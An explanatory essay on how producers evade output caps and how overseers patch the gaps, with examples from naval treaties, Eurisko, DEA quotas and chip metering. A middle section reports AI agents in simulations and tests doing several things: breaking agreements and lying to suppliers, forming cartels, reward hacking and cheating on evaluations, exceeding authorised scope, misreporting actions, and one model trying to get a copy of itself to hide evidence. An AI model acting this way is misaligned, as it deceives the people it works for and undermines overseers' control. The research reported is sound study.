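After each patch, navies still wanted stronger fleets and Lenat still wanted to win. As the easier ways around a cap are closed, its shadow price rises, which also makes cheating more attractive. Before 1930, a navy that wanted more cruisers could build them, so it had little reason to understate their size unless they were over 10,000 tons. Once total cruiser tonnage was capped, a navy could build an extra ton for every ton it didn't declare.

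Closing a gap can also move activity to where the overseer cannot easily see it. Foreign observers could count a navy's cruisers and estimate the size of their guns, but they could not weigh a ship. The 1930 treaty required governments to report displacement but gave nobody the right to check it. Similarly, an inspector at the pump plant's gate would see kits leaving, but orders placed with an outside supplier would appear only in that supplier's records.

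Closing one gap sometimes makes another cheaper to use. Suppose the overseer bans kits and publishes the pump's drawings for any workshop to use, so that customers can still get repairs. More firms can now make the whole pump, and competition cuts the extra cost of an outside order from 30 to 8. The controller gained 90 on each kit before the ban but now gains 92 on each outside order, and so ends up better off.

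Each new rule also has to work with all the old ones. A rulebook with 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, and the 101st rule adds another 100. Most pairs are harmless, but someone has to check them, and a program that simulates thousands of cases may do this faster than the people who wrote the rules.

It also matters whether a new rule removes a dividing line or draws another. The 1930 treaty counted carriers "whatever its displacement", so a navy could no longer keep a carrier out of its allowance by making it small. But the same treaty divided cruisers at 6.1 inches, and Japan chose guns of exactly that calibre. The treaty also let the United States exchange each of its last three heavy cruisers, at about 10,000 tons apiece, for 15,166 tons of light ones. By that estimate of their relative worth, a light cruiser that could later take heavy guns used up about a third less allowance than its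 eventual strength would have justified.

### When the patching ends

The overseer can stop closing gaps because every remaining way around the cap costs producers more than it earns them, even if the overseer doesn't know about some of them.

It can also stop because the options run out. Suppose a controller has N profitable options, and each patch closes one and opens r new profitable ones on average. If r is below 1:

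patches needed ≈ N / (1 − r)

If there are four options and patching them opens no new ones, four patches are enough. If every second patch opens a new option, r is 0.5 and the overseer needs about eight. At r = 0.9 it takes about 40, and once r reaches 1 the list no longer shrinks. Lenat was in effect claiming that r was above 1 in 1982, though not all the loopholes he had in mind were necessarily worth using.

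The formula assumes that the overseer notices each option in use and that the controller finds no others by itself. But the overseer does not notice hidden routes, such as a false displacement figure, and the controller does find other options in what Yudkowsky calls a rich domain, such as a game with 10⁵⁰ possible ships.

Both real sequences stopped before reaching either of these endings. Japan left the naval treaties, which then lapsed along with their totals. The tournament organisers planned more changes for 1983, including a ban on fuel tanks that ships could drop, which Lenat expected would force a complete redesign. But he stopped competing, "semi-voluntarily" according to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, so nobody found out whether the rules would have held.

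### Did the caps still work?

The naval record also supports a more favourable reading, in which each patch made evasion harder and the caps kept fleets smaller than they would otherwise have been. The 1922 treaty initially let the United States, the British Empire and Japan keep 50 capital ships between them. After the disposals agreed in 1930, they were due to have 39. Building more cruisers could not fully make up for the reduction, because a cruiser with 8-inch guns cannot do a battleship's job.

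The false declarations were also small compared with the totals. If each of the four Mogamis was 2,500 tons over its declared weight, Japan gained 10,000 tons. That is a tenth of its light cruiser allowance, but only 1.3% of the roughly 763,000 tons the two treaties allowed it across capital ships, carriers, cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The workarounds also reduced quality. The Mogamis needed strengthening that reduced their speed, and Taigei spent much of its first four years under repair or waiting for it.

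Governments in the 1930s were short of money and might have built fewer ships without any treaty, so we cannot credit the caps with the whole reduction. Tonnage is also a poor measure of fighting power, which can grow while total tonnage stays fixed.

Eurisko also stayed within the game's main cap, spending no more than its trillion credits in either year. Its opponents had the same limit, and Eurisko won because it got more for its credits. The cap gave everyone the same budget, but it did not produce battles between believable fleets, if that was what the organisers wanted.

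Patching worked less well on the pump plant than on the navies because the plant's substitutes were close to the original. A buyer who assembles a kit has the same pump as before, so the first three patches did not reduce the total. A navy that replaced a battleship with cruisers, or a carrier with a converted tender, lost much of what it had wanted. An overseer can therefore judge a patch partly by how much the controller loses by moving to the next option, even if that move is inevitable.

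## What AI agents have done when they buy, schedule and delegate under limits

Lenat pruned Eurisko's ideas, but language-model agents now run small businesses with much less supervision. They order stock, set prices and negotiate with suppliers, as a production controller would. When one of these agents defeats a limit, the overseer needs to know why. Suppose an agent is the controller at the pump plant, which may store 500 sets of parts, and an inspector finds 1,000. The agent may have forecast badly, which is incompetence. It may have misread the rule as allowing 500 sets for each of two pump models. Or it may have kept the extra sets on purpose, to assemble when the cap ends. Better software would fix the forecasting and clearer wording would prevent the misreading, but neither would remove a motive to evade.

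### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, built a simulation in which an agent runs one vending machine, ordering from wholesalers and setting prices. In one run described in *Vending-Bench* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not stock the machine. It misread its situation and gained nothing from the mistake. It emailed an imaginary executive team, announced that the business had closed, and then protested about "unauthorized fees" when the simulation kept charging it.

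Vending-Bench 2 lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, according to Epoch AI, which averages five runs for each model. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten payments. These limits restrict what the agent can spend but don't cap how much it may sell.

In 2025 Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in its San Francisco office. Willison quotes the agent's instructions in *Project Vend*. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, it had room for about 30 of each product, and it should not make orders "excessively larger than this". The agent sold metal cubes for less than they cost and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee questioned its discounts, it announced that it would end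 them, then brought them back within days. Because the discounts were at its own expense, incompetence is a better explanation than deliberate evasion for why it broke its own rule.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and a second agent acting as chief executive. The chief executive told the shopkeeper agent that it needed approval for every financial decision and could not sell anything at a margin below 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But the chief executive also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which gave up an item's whole price where a discount would have given up only part. It refused more than 100 requests for lenient treatment but approved about eight times as many.

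The patch seems to have moved activity to refunds, the nearest option it did not count, since a refund does not change the margin on the listed price. This worked against the agents' goal of making money, because refunds lost it. Anthropic suspects that training the agents to be helpful made them too generous, and notes that the manager ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared its blind spots. It does not give the number of refunds, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the saving they cancelled.

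The shopkeeper also tried to hire an employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which it had no authority to do. Separately, both agents were ready to agree to a type of fixed-price onion contract that American law bans. The agents dropped each plan when a person pointed out the problem, so they seem more likely to have been unaware of the limits than to have been evading them.

The shopkeeper could not pay suppliers itself, so every purchase had to go through a person. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at seven real office vending machines. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, while people could help with ordering and restocking for a fee. These trials are therefore poor evidence of what an agent would do if it could buy unsupervised.

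### Rivals and suppliers

Simulations from 2026 show clearer signs of deliberate rule-breaking. Andon Labs had Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 run competing vending machines for a simulated year and email each other under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, secretly cutting prices while appearing to cooperate, and lied to suppliers.

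The agents broke these price agreements instead of working around them, which they could have done by keeping to the agreed price and adding a free snack. Breaking the agreements also carried little risk because nobody enforced them. The agents could email a manager, but the manager could not change anything, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* points out.

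Another model, Claude Fable 5, proposed something closer to delegated production. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* quotes its plan to sell wholesale to a competitor and create "a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". An agent with a cap on its own sales could use such an arrangement to sell through its rival. Fable 5 had no cap and was pursuing profit and control over the rival's prices. In other Andon Labs simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

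The behaviour varies between models. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices and sent competitors to expensive suppliers, according to Futurism. Andon Labs found that such tactics largely disappeared in the later Opus 4.8 but returned in Fable 5. The simulation rewards only the final bank balance, so it is better evidence about agents with a narrow goal than about agents whose instructions include obeying the law.

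### Factories and plant equipment

Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, tested agents in Factorio, a computer game about building automated factories. The agents wrote short programs to place machines, connect them and read the results. In each of 24 tasks, an agent had 128 steps to build a production line that reached a target rate, such as 16 plastic bars a minute. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 7 tasks. In one run, GPT-4o made the same programming error 78 times in a row.

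In a second setting, the agents had 5,000 steps to build the largest factory they could. Only Claude consistently spent resources on research. The research gave it electric drills after about 3,000 steps, and its production score rose from about 200,000 to 300,000. Claude gave up immediate output to build capacity, as a capped plant might, but it had been instructed to do that.

Hopkins and colleagues saw no direct case of an agent exploiting the game or its programming interface to raise its score, though agents occasionally triggered a game reset. This null result is weak because the researchers did not train the agents on the score and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The targets were also minimums, so making too much was never a breach. The game records everything the factory makes, so a researcher could cap one product and check whether stocks of its parts grew.

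More recent agents can still manage stock badly. In *AutoVend* (2026), agents supply a network of vending machines from a shared warehouse and pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five agents did worse than a simple rule-based stock policy. An overseer who finds a surplus in such a warehouse should probably suspect poor planning first.

*Narrow and Deep* (2026) describes the closest real case to a plant controller, a language-model agent that adjusted equipment controlling temperature and humidity. Every command had to pass through a safety layer with fixed limits. Over 14 runs, the layer blocked 25 of the agent's 61 commands. Fifteen of the blocked commands were attempts to change a setting that was off limits in that run. Eleven of those 15 involved the chilled-water setting, which the plant's own guidance recommends adjusting together with another setting, so the agent may have been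 following good engineering advice that conflicted with the limit.

In one run, the agent used up its total allowance of changes but kept asking for more, and the run ended after five refusals in a row. The safety layer left it no other way to make the changes. In another run, the agent sent no commands for over three hours but reported five changes, and gave readings to confirm four of them. When it noticed that the setting had not moved, it blamed the plant. An overseer relying on its reports would have had a false record, though the error brought the agent no obvious benefit.

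There appears to be no documented case in the research literature of an AI-run factory evading a production cap. Papers on such factories mostly describe designs and possible risks. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), for example, describes agents that plan production and purchasing, and a system that checks a proposed order against schedules, stock limits and approval rules. *Agent Manufacturing* (2026) warns that several agents may each make a choice that is sensible for their own part of the work but produce a bad result together. The lack of a case is only mildly reassuring, because few factories give an agent that much control and an evasion that left the count correct might never be noticed.

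### Limits that agents share or pass on

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, tested whether individually sensible choices could together break a limit in a simulated customer-service department. A customer contacted five agents in turn, in roles such as support, billing and retention. Each agent could pay a small amount of compensation on its own authority, but the company capped the customer's total at $40 a quarter. The combined payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs, and this happened at least once with each of the ten models tested.

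The agents could look up earlier payments, but when the researchers put more pressure on them to perform, the agents checked less often and paid more. This fits neglect better than a plan to split the payments, although the total alone is not enough to tell the two apart. The pump plant would face the same problem if five purchasing agents shared a limit of 1,000 outside pumps but could each order 400. They could order 2,000 pumps in total while each obeyed its own limit.

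In a second test, an agent passed a request for information to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 70 of 90 runs, restricted information reached someone who was not entitled to it. The specialist could have checked what the person was allowed to see, but never did. The limit applied to the person who asked, and it was lost when one agent handed the work to the other. When the researchers changed the system to send the person's permissions with the request, there were no such disclosures in 20 new runs, and the specialist's side still answered every time.

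*Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested a support agent that was allowed to refund at most $500 at a time. Its operator asked for an immediate refund of $1,200, which the agent was supposed to refer to someone with more authority. When the refund tool had no built-in limit, a refund went through in 54 of 60 trials. When the platform enforced the limit, no refund above $500 went through.

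In nine of the 60 trials with an enforced limit, however, the agent paid a smaller refund instead, without the customer's agreement. The payment stayed within the limit, but the limit was meant to have someone else decide. The agent may only have been trying to help as far as it could, so the result does not establish intent. To prevent such refunds, the designers would need another rule, such as requiring the customer's recorded consent.

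### Closing a loophole and measuring again

People who design tests for AI agents often have to patch the tests because an agent may find a way to score well without doing the task. Some then rerun the patched test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), a set of fixes cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks that agents completed stayed at about 83%. The most effective single fix cut exploits by 41.5%, and all the fixes together cut them by 87.7%, so different fixes seem to have blocked different exploits.

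*StoreBench* (2026) had similar success with a simulated shop. Its developers audited 756 trials, fixed each exploit they found and added it to a test program that retries them all. After the fixes, this program scored 0.04, while honest trading strategies scored between 0.46 and 0.76. The known exploits were no longer effective, but the program tests only those, so others may remain.

*EAIR* also reports that after the researchers repaired the compensation system, the total stayed within $40 in all 20 new runs. Across all five of the paper's scenarios, the targeted failure recurred in 3 of 100 runs after repairs. The results give no sign that the repairs moved the failures elsewhere. An auditing agent reported other problems in 30 of the 97 runs without the targeted failure, compared with 33 of 56 such runs before the repairs. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the new runs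 used a single model.

Patching works less well when an agent keeps searching for new exploits. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) found that leading models could exploit 323 of 1,968 test environments (16%). One agent then tried to exploit a test, a second blocked the exploits it found, and a third made sure that an honest solution still passed. Blocking one exploit often led the first agent to others that had not been visible before. Because that agent was instructed to cheat, the results are evidence of how many gaps exist, not of how often an ordinary agent would use them.

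#### Training against the patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, went further and trained models while the rules changed. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real regulations from which they had removed later amendments. Nobody told the model to look for loopholes. In each round it read the regulation, the scoring rule and the patches so far, and then wrote several plans. A second model worked out what each plan would do and gave it a score. The reward for training was:

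reward = η + q if the plan obeys every patch, and 0 otherwise

Here η is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 otherwise, and q is the plan's rank in that round, from 0 to 1. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch to close it and added the patch to the rules for the next round.

In the settings based on real regulations, the trained model found 61% of the loopholes that legislators or regulators later closed. In the setting based on US generic drug law, the first patches matched a 2003 change in the law and a 2013 court ruling. Later patches limited how far a company could extend its exclusive rights by reformulating a drug, a form of relabelling that Congress has discussed but not banned.

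In five settings, training was extended from 10 rounds to 100. The model kept finding loopholes throughout, but most of the best scores came early. Some later plans used the same underlying trick, reworded to fit the patches. The patches reduced what was left to gain, much as in the pump plant's option table, where each patch leaves the controller with a less profitable option.

Multiplying the penalties by up to 20 delayed the first loophole but hardly changed how many the model found. This is probably because the penalties applied only to outcomes the scoring rule already treated as bad, and a loophole avoids those outcomes. Several changes to the training method also had limited effect, and the best cut the share of known loopholes found from 70% to 57% in three settings. When the researchers asked the model to judge its own plans, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes.

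Without any further training, the same model found 54% of the historical loopholes when it wrote a large number of plans, though it may have already known some of them from public records. When the researchers moved the settings to invented worlds, writing many plans found 61% of the planted loopholes, compared with 52% for training. Training may therefore add less to a model's ability to find loopholes than the headline figure suggests.

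Liu and colleagues also caution that language models both simulated the world and judged success, and that they tested only models with public weights. They treat the results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real damage. The comparison with *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is probably the most useful part for a production cap. In that benchmark, a set of fixes worked well when researchers retested the agents, whereas in Liu and colleagues' study the reward favoured any plan that obeyed the latest patch and still scored higher. A plant that keeps retraining its controller on profit would be closer to the second case.

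### Cheating and authorised scope

How much an agent seems to achieve can depend on whether the evaluator counts results obtained by cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

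| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours (range 5 to 40) |
| Left out | 71 hours (range 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | Over 270 hours |

The same attempts gave three results that differed more than twentyfold, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. The problem is like deciding whether a kit counts as a pump, but here the doubtful items made up much of the total. Some of the strategies broke explicit rules, so incompetence is a poor explanation for them. But METR notes that the wording of tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

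OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that the company had noticed and reported them, but said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Similarly, an overseer who sees violations of a production cap fall after each patch may not know whether there are fewer violations or they are better hidden. METR tested the model on software work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

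In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond its authorised work without checking back, and sometimes misreported its actions. It could also use outside tools or services when this might be unsafe, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. The same month, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in an OpenAI training run consulted an outside chatbot.

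The model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, Digital Trends reports. A factory would want a controller that finds another supplier when castings arrive late, but the same persistence could lead it to an outside supplier when the cap stops production. The press reports do not include how often the model exceeded its scope or whether its instructions were clear, so readers cannot tell whether it deliberately circumvented its limits or misread them.

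## Counting every stage and every transfer

An overseer often cannot tell whether a producer is evading its cap or has misunderstood it. Rules that count every stage of production and every sale between producers work the same way in both cases. The American drug quotas are the most complete example of such rules in use.

### Who needs a quota

DEA's governing rule, *Management of Quotas for Controlled Substances and List I Chemicals* (2023), defines three kinds of quota for the most tightly controlled drugs. The aggregate production quota is the national limit on each substance. An individual manufacturing quota limits how much active ingredient each bulk manufacturer may make. A procurement quota limits how much of the ingredient a firm may acquire to turn into tablets, vials or other substances.

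A gram of oxycodone therefore counts against the bulk manufacturer's limit when made and against the tablet company's limit when bought. Under similar rules, the pump plant would need a quota to make sets of parts, and any factory that bought them would need one too.

Before shipping to a manufacturer, a seller must obtain a certificate that the order fits within the manufacturer's procurement quota. Until the 2023 rule, this duty did not clearly apply to distributors, because the drafters of the original regulations did not anticipate that distributors would move drugs between manufacturers. Some manufacturers bought from distributors without showing any quota. These purchases were recorded as ordinary sales, which inflated DEA's estimate of medical need. Because DEA uses that estimate to set the aggregate quota, these purchases could help to raise the quota.

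DEA put the total cost of closing this gap at only $35,241, counting about 3,000 such orders a year and 15 minutes of staff time for each. But the certificate is only a written declaration by the buyer, so a dishonest firm could show the same allowance to two sellers. DEA would have to compare the firms' reports to notice, much as China's rare-earth traceability system allows officials to do.

### Five uses for the same material

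A count of every transfer can include the same material several times. Suppose a tablet company buys 100 kilograms of an ingredient, sends it to a contractor for milling and gets it back. A simple tally of receipts would show 300 kilograms. DEA avoids this by dividing manufacturing and procurement quotas into five uses:

- Commercial sale covers ingredient that a firm first acquires to make approved products.
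- Transfer covers material that goes back to an earlier firm, for example after milling or coating.
- Product development covers trials and test batches, and comes with no stock allowance.
- Replacement covers material that a firm meant to sell but had to destroy.
- Packaging and labelling covers material that a firm receives only for that work, and does not count towards the aggregate quota.

A firm may not use quota granted for one purpose for another. Replacement quota is the most obvious target for abuse, because a firm could falsely report that a batch had spoiled and then make another. DEA reviews the destruction records, decides each case separately and replaces only material from the current year.

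One company asked DEA to let it move material between categories simply by notifying the agency. DEA declined, arguing that this would let manufacturers exceed official estimates of legitimate need. It gave the example of the painkiller propoxyphene, which the Food and Drug Administration asked manufacturers to withdraw in 2010 because of heart risks. DEA then refused all quota for the domestic market in 2011.

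The separate national limits for conversion and for sale can be very different. These are some that the Drug Enforcement Administration set in January for 2026:

| Substance | For conversion (tonnes) | For sale (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Oxymorphone | 31.8 | 0.46 |
| Noroxymorphone | 24.8 | 0.0025 |
| Morphine | 2.4 | 23.0 |
| Oxycodone | 0.44 | 50.2 |

Oxymorphone is a strong painkiller, but nearly all of its quota is for making other substances. A single limit on both uses would have to allow about 32 tonnes, and it would not stop firms from selling all of that as painkillers, almost 70 times the present quota for sale.

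Some intermediates have their own quotas. The 2026 list allows 27.7 tonnes of methadone intermediate and 25.6 tonnes of methadone. It also allows 45.7 tonnes of oripavine, a poppy compound that chemists can turn into oxymorphone and then into noroxymorphone. The same material can count against a quota at each step, so adding up the quotas would greatly overstate how much medicine they allow.

### Limits on stock

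DEA includes a stock allowance in each quota, set as a share of the firm's estimated net disposal, which is roughly the amount the firm expects to send out in a year. If stock rises too far above the allowance, the quota is suspended automatically until stock falls again.

| Type of quota | Stock allowance | Quota stops above | Quota resumes below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 40% | 55% | 50% |
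| Procurement, most products | 35% | 50% | 45% |
| Procurement, liquid injectables | 50% | 65% | 60% |

A firm that has used its whole quota can ask for more if its stock drops below 30%, 25% or 40% respectively. A firm with good cause can also ask to exceed the upper limit, for example to finish a batch.

For the pump plant, which sells 12,000 pumps a year, the 40% allowance would be 4,800 sets of parts and the upper limit 6,600. With the component lines running flat out, the store would pass 6,600 early in the fourth month, and the lines would have to stop until it fell below 6,000. A second limit would apply over the whole year. DEA sets a manufacturing quota at expected disposal plus the allowance, minus the stock already on hand:

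quota for sets = 12,000 + 4,800 − opening stock

A plant that started with an empty store could make 16,800 sets in the first year and 12,000 in the second. Its surplus would stop growing at 4,800 sets, whereas without limits it would reach 24,000 after a year. That allowance, nearly five months' sales, is still generous for a plant that can make its own parts within weeks.

Manufacturers asked DEA to clarify that stock excludes material not yet in saleable form. The final rule did not add this exclusion, which would have exempted the kind of stockpile that the pump plant's counter does not record.

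### Delays and shortages

Counting every stage and transfer takes time. In 2017 DEA processed 1,752 initial applications and 2,299 requests for changes. It found that requests in 2019 usually took four to eight weeks, and averaged 57 days from October to December. The drug company Teva reported that 15 of its 36 requests that year took at least nine weeks, including seven that took 13 to 15 weeks. DEA blamed delays partly on incomplete or badly written applications, and said that stocks had been large enough to cover the delays.

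Tighter stock limits also make production less efficient, because smaller, more frequent batches require more cleaning and waste more product. DEA estimated the cost at $26.4 million a year by applying one large company's estimate of $600,000 to all 44 bulk manufacturers, and acknowledged that the true cost could be lower. It could not estimate the benefits, and conceded that there might be no published studies linking larger stocks at manufacturers to more diversion. It justified the limits by citing thefts in its enforcement records and its judgement that excess supply increases the risk of diversion.

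When COVID-19 patients needed ventilators in 2020, manufacturers of injectable drugs held almost a year's worth of stock, based on the previous year's sales, and still had unused quota. Hospitals reported shortages almost immediately because the stock was not in the formulations and strengths they needed. DEA granted more quota in under five working days, but manufacturers said they needed 30 to 42 days to turn ingredient into finished product. DEA concluded that being able to change quotas quickly mattered more than holding large stocks. Measuring stock in grams can also mislead, because the total does not show whether hospitals can use the stock.

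In comments on the 2026 quotas, many patients said that doctors prescribe too little because they fear prosecution, and several warned that people in pain would turn to illegal fentanyl. The Drug Enforcement Administration replied that its rules do not restrict what licensed practitioners may prescribe and that its quotas are meant to reduce overdoses from diverted medicines. Other commenters objected that the agency relies too much on past trends, and it answered that it also uses forecasts from the Food and Drug Administration and current information from manufacturers. When one manufacturer asked to see the underlying data, the agency refused because they include other firms' confidential information.

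The hospital purchasing group Premier (2025) warned that lower quotas could worsen shortages of injectable opioids, and called for a complete overhaul of the system. In May 2026 DEA proposed to collect data on manufacturers' production cycles and split some use categories further to prevent shortages. Wosińska and Graham (2026), in *Comments on DEA's proposed rule on manufacturing and procurement quotas*, argue that this misdiagnoses the problem. They say DEA needs the extra data only because it releases quota in instalments, and that the data will help only if DEA has the flexibility to act on them.

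Late decisions make planning harder. Anson (2026), in *DEA Cuts Oxycodone Supply, But Raises Production of Morphine in Surprise Move*, reports that the final quotas for 2026 came 35 days after the legal deadline. A quota can also become too small when demand shifts. Anson (2026), in *DEA Plans Minor Cuts in Opioid Supply in 2027*, writes that DEA has proposed 20.8% more hydromorphone for 2027 after manufacturers reported shortages of the injectable form. A 142% rise in exports had contributed to those shortages.

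Quotas are only one possible cause of a shortage. The standards body USP (2026) names low prices, complex manufacturing, geographic concentration and quality problems as the main causes of drug shortages in general, and finds that sterile injectables account for 71% of shortages. DEA says it has seen manufacturers request more quota while holding back finished products to create an artificial shortage, though it does not say how often. If an overseer raises a cap whenever customers complain, the controller has a reason to withhold supply.

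The quotas' record is also limited evidence of how well such rules resist a determined producer, because many of the quotas did not constrain production. On average, bulk manufacturers made only 61.7% of the hydrocodone and 85.2% of the fentanyl that their quotas allowed.

### Material balance

One of DEA's arguments for smaller stocks is that thieves can take small amounts from a large stock without anyone noticing. A material balance is the usual way to look for such losses. The inspector calculates any gap in the records:

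gap = opening stock + inflows − outflows − closing stock

Suppose the pump plant begins a month with 1,000 sets of parts, makes 1,000 more and assembles 1,000 into pumps. It should have 1,000 sets left. If the controller has secretly sent 20 to another workshop, the inspector finds 980, a gap of 20.

No count is perfect, however. Suppose that mistakes in counting and recording typically produce a gap of about 30 sets in either direction, even when nothing is missing. A gap of 20 then proves nothing. Over a longer period the missing sets add up faster than the errors, which partly cancel out if each month's error is independent of the others. After n months:

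missing sets = 20 × n

typical error = 30 × √n

After a year, 240 sets are missing and the typical error is about 104. If the inspector investigates any gap larger than twice the typical error, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the inspector has about a 9% chance of noticing the diversion from the first month's figure and a 62% chance from the annual figure. A plant that diverts nothing would be investigated about 2% of the time.

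Slower diversion is harder to catch, so the controller can take more sets before being detected. At 20 sets a month, the expected gap reaches twice the typical error after nine months, by which time the controller has taken 180 sets. At 10 a month, it takes three years, and the controller has taken 360.

Whether the errors are independent makes a large difference. If a faulty counter misses 30 newly made sets every month, the errors don't cancel out. They add up to 360 in a year, enough to conceal 240 missing sets. Mistakes in counting the stock do less harm than the formula suggests, because each month's closing stock is the next month's opening stock. Only mistakes in the first and last counts affect the annual total.

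The balance also depends on honest reporting of scrap. If the controller reports the 20 sets as damaged and the inspector accepts this as an outflow, the gap disappears. One remedy is to require destruction records, as DEA does, and the overseer of the pump plant could ask to see the damaged parts. A controller could also hide bearings by fitting them into rotors, so an inspector who balances bearings has to use the physical echelon stock, which includes bearings already in rotors.

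The records can balance perfectly even when the cap is not working. If the plant makes 2,000 surplus sets, records them correctly and keeps them in the store, the gap is zero. The overseer needs a separate limit on stock to prevent this stockpiling.

#### The nuclear version

Nuclear inspectors call the gap "material unaccounted for", or MUF. They calculate it for a defined area of a plant between two physical inventories:

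MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period, X is what entered, Y is what left and PE is the physical inventory at the end. A positive figure means less material is present than the records indicate. This does not prove theft, since material can stick in pipes or remain in waste, and measurements can be faulty.

Large plants handle so much material that even a small percentage error in measurement can hide enough for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make one. If a plant handled 8,000 kilograms a year and could measure it to within 1%, the annual error could be up to 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. A monthly balance would cover about 670 kilograms, with an error of up to about 7 kilograms, but small diversions could still go unnoticed for several months. Inspectors therefore also use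 seals and cameras, which can reveal that someone has moved material even if they can't measure exactly how much.

The pump plant's overseer has an easier task in one respect, because sets of parts are separate items that someone can count and number, whereas plutonium in solution has to be measured.

### Chips that need unlocking

Chip designers face a similar problem with less information. Many pay another company to manufacture their chips, and that company has everything it needs to make more than they ordered and sell the extra chips. A designer who sees only the delivered chips cannot do a material balance.

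Hardware metering takes a different approach. It leaves the factory free to make extra chips, but none of them works until the designer unlocks it. Yousra Alkabani and Farinaz Koushanfar described one version in 2007. A chip's control circuit moves between a set of states according to fixed rules. The designer adds a very large number of extra states in which the chip does nothing useful, and the procedure is then:

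1. Tiny random differences in manufacturing make each chip start up in its own extra state.
2. The factory reads that state and sends it to the designer.
3. The designer, who knows the rules for moving between the extra states, works out a series of inputs that leads to the normal starting state.
4. The factory enters this series, which acts as a key for that chip, and the chip begins to work.

Adding 64 bits of memory gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible states, too many for the factory to find a key by guessing. The designer controls the number of working chips by limiting the number of keys, so it doesn't have to trust the factory's count.

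#### Known weaknesses

The factory has the complete layout of the chip, so it can study the lock or try to remove it. Researchers have broken related locks without removing them. In 2015 Pramod Subramanyan, Sayak Ray and Sharad Malik showed how to attack logic locking, in which a circuit gives correct answers only with the right key. The attacker needs the circuit's design and one unlocked chip. A program finds an input for which two possible keys would give different answers, tries that input on the unlocked chip, and discards every key that gives the wrong answer. It repeats this until only working keys remain. Designers have since proposed stronger locks, and researchers have found attacks on many of them.

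The start-up state can also change with temperature or age, which may stop an honest customer's key from working. Designers can correct small changes, but doing so makes the circuit more complicated. However good the circuit is, the method fails if the keys leak or an employee sells them.

A factory could falsely claim waste here too, by unlocking a good chip, reporting that it failed its test and asking for another key. The designer can respond by testing the chips itself or by demanding back those reported as failed, much as DEA asks for destruction records before it grants replacement quota.

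Locked chips can pile up without limit. They are harmless while the lock holds, but if someone breaks it, they all become usable at once. Limiting the stockpile would reduce that risk, but the designer would then have to inspect the factory after all.

#### One scarce part for each pump

The same idea can work without a lock if the overseer issues one essential part for each permitted unit. Suppose every pump needs an electronic motor controller that only the overseer can supply, and the plant receives 1,000 a month. The plant may still store 12,000 sets of the other parts, but its latent output cannot exceed the number of controllers it has. Selling the pumps as kits does not get around the cap either, because a pump built from a kit without the controller will not run.

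Issued parts restrict an outside supplier only if its pumps also need them, so the scheme should cover every pump maker whose output the cap is meant to limit. The overseer also has to deal with leftover parts. If the plant sells only 800 pumps in one month, it has 200 spare parts, and after several slow months it could finish far more than 1,000 pumps at once. Parts that expire or a smaller delivery the next month would prevent this.

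The scheme fails if the part, like any counted unit, is easy to replace. A water pump could probably run on an ordinary motor controller from another shop, and an engineer could design a pump that needed no controller. A specialised chip might be harder to replace than anything in a pump. Relying on one source is also risky for an honest plant, since a late delivery from the overseer would stop production.

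### What remains uncounted

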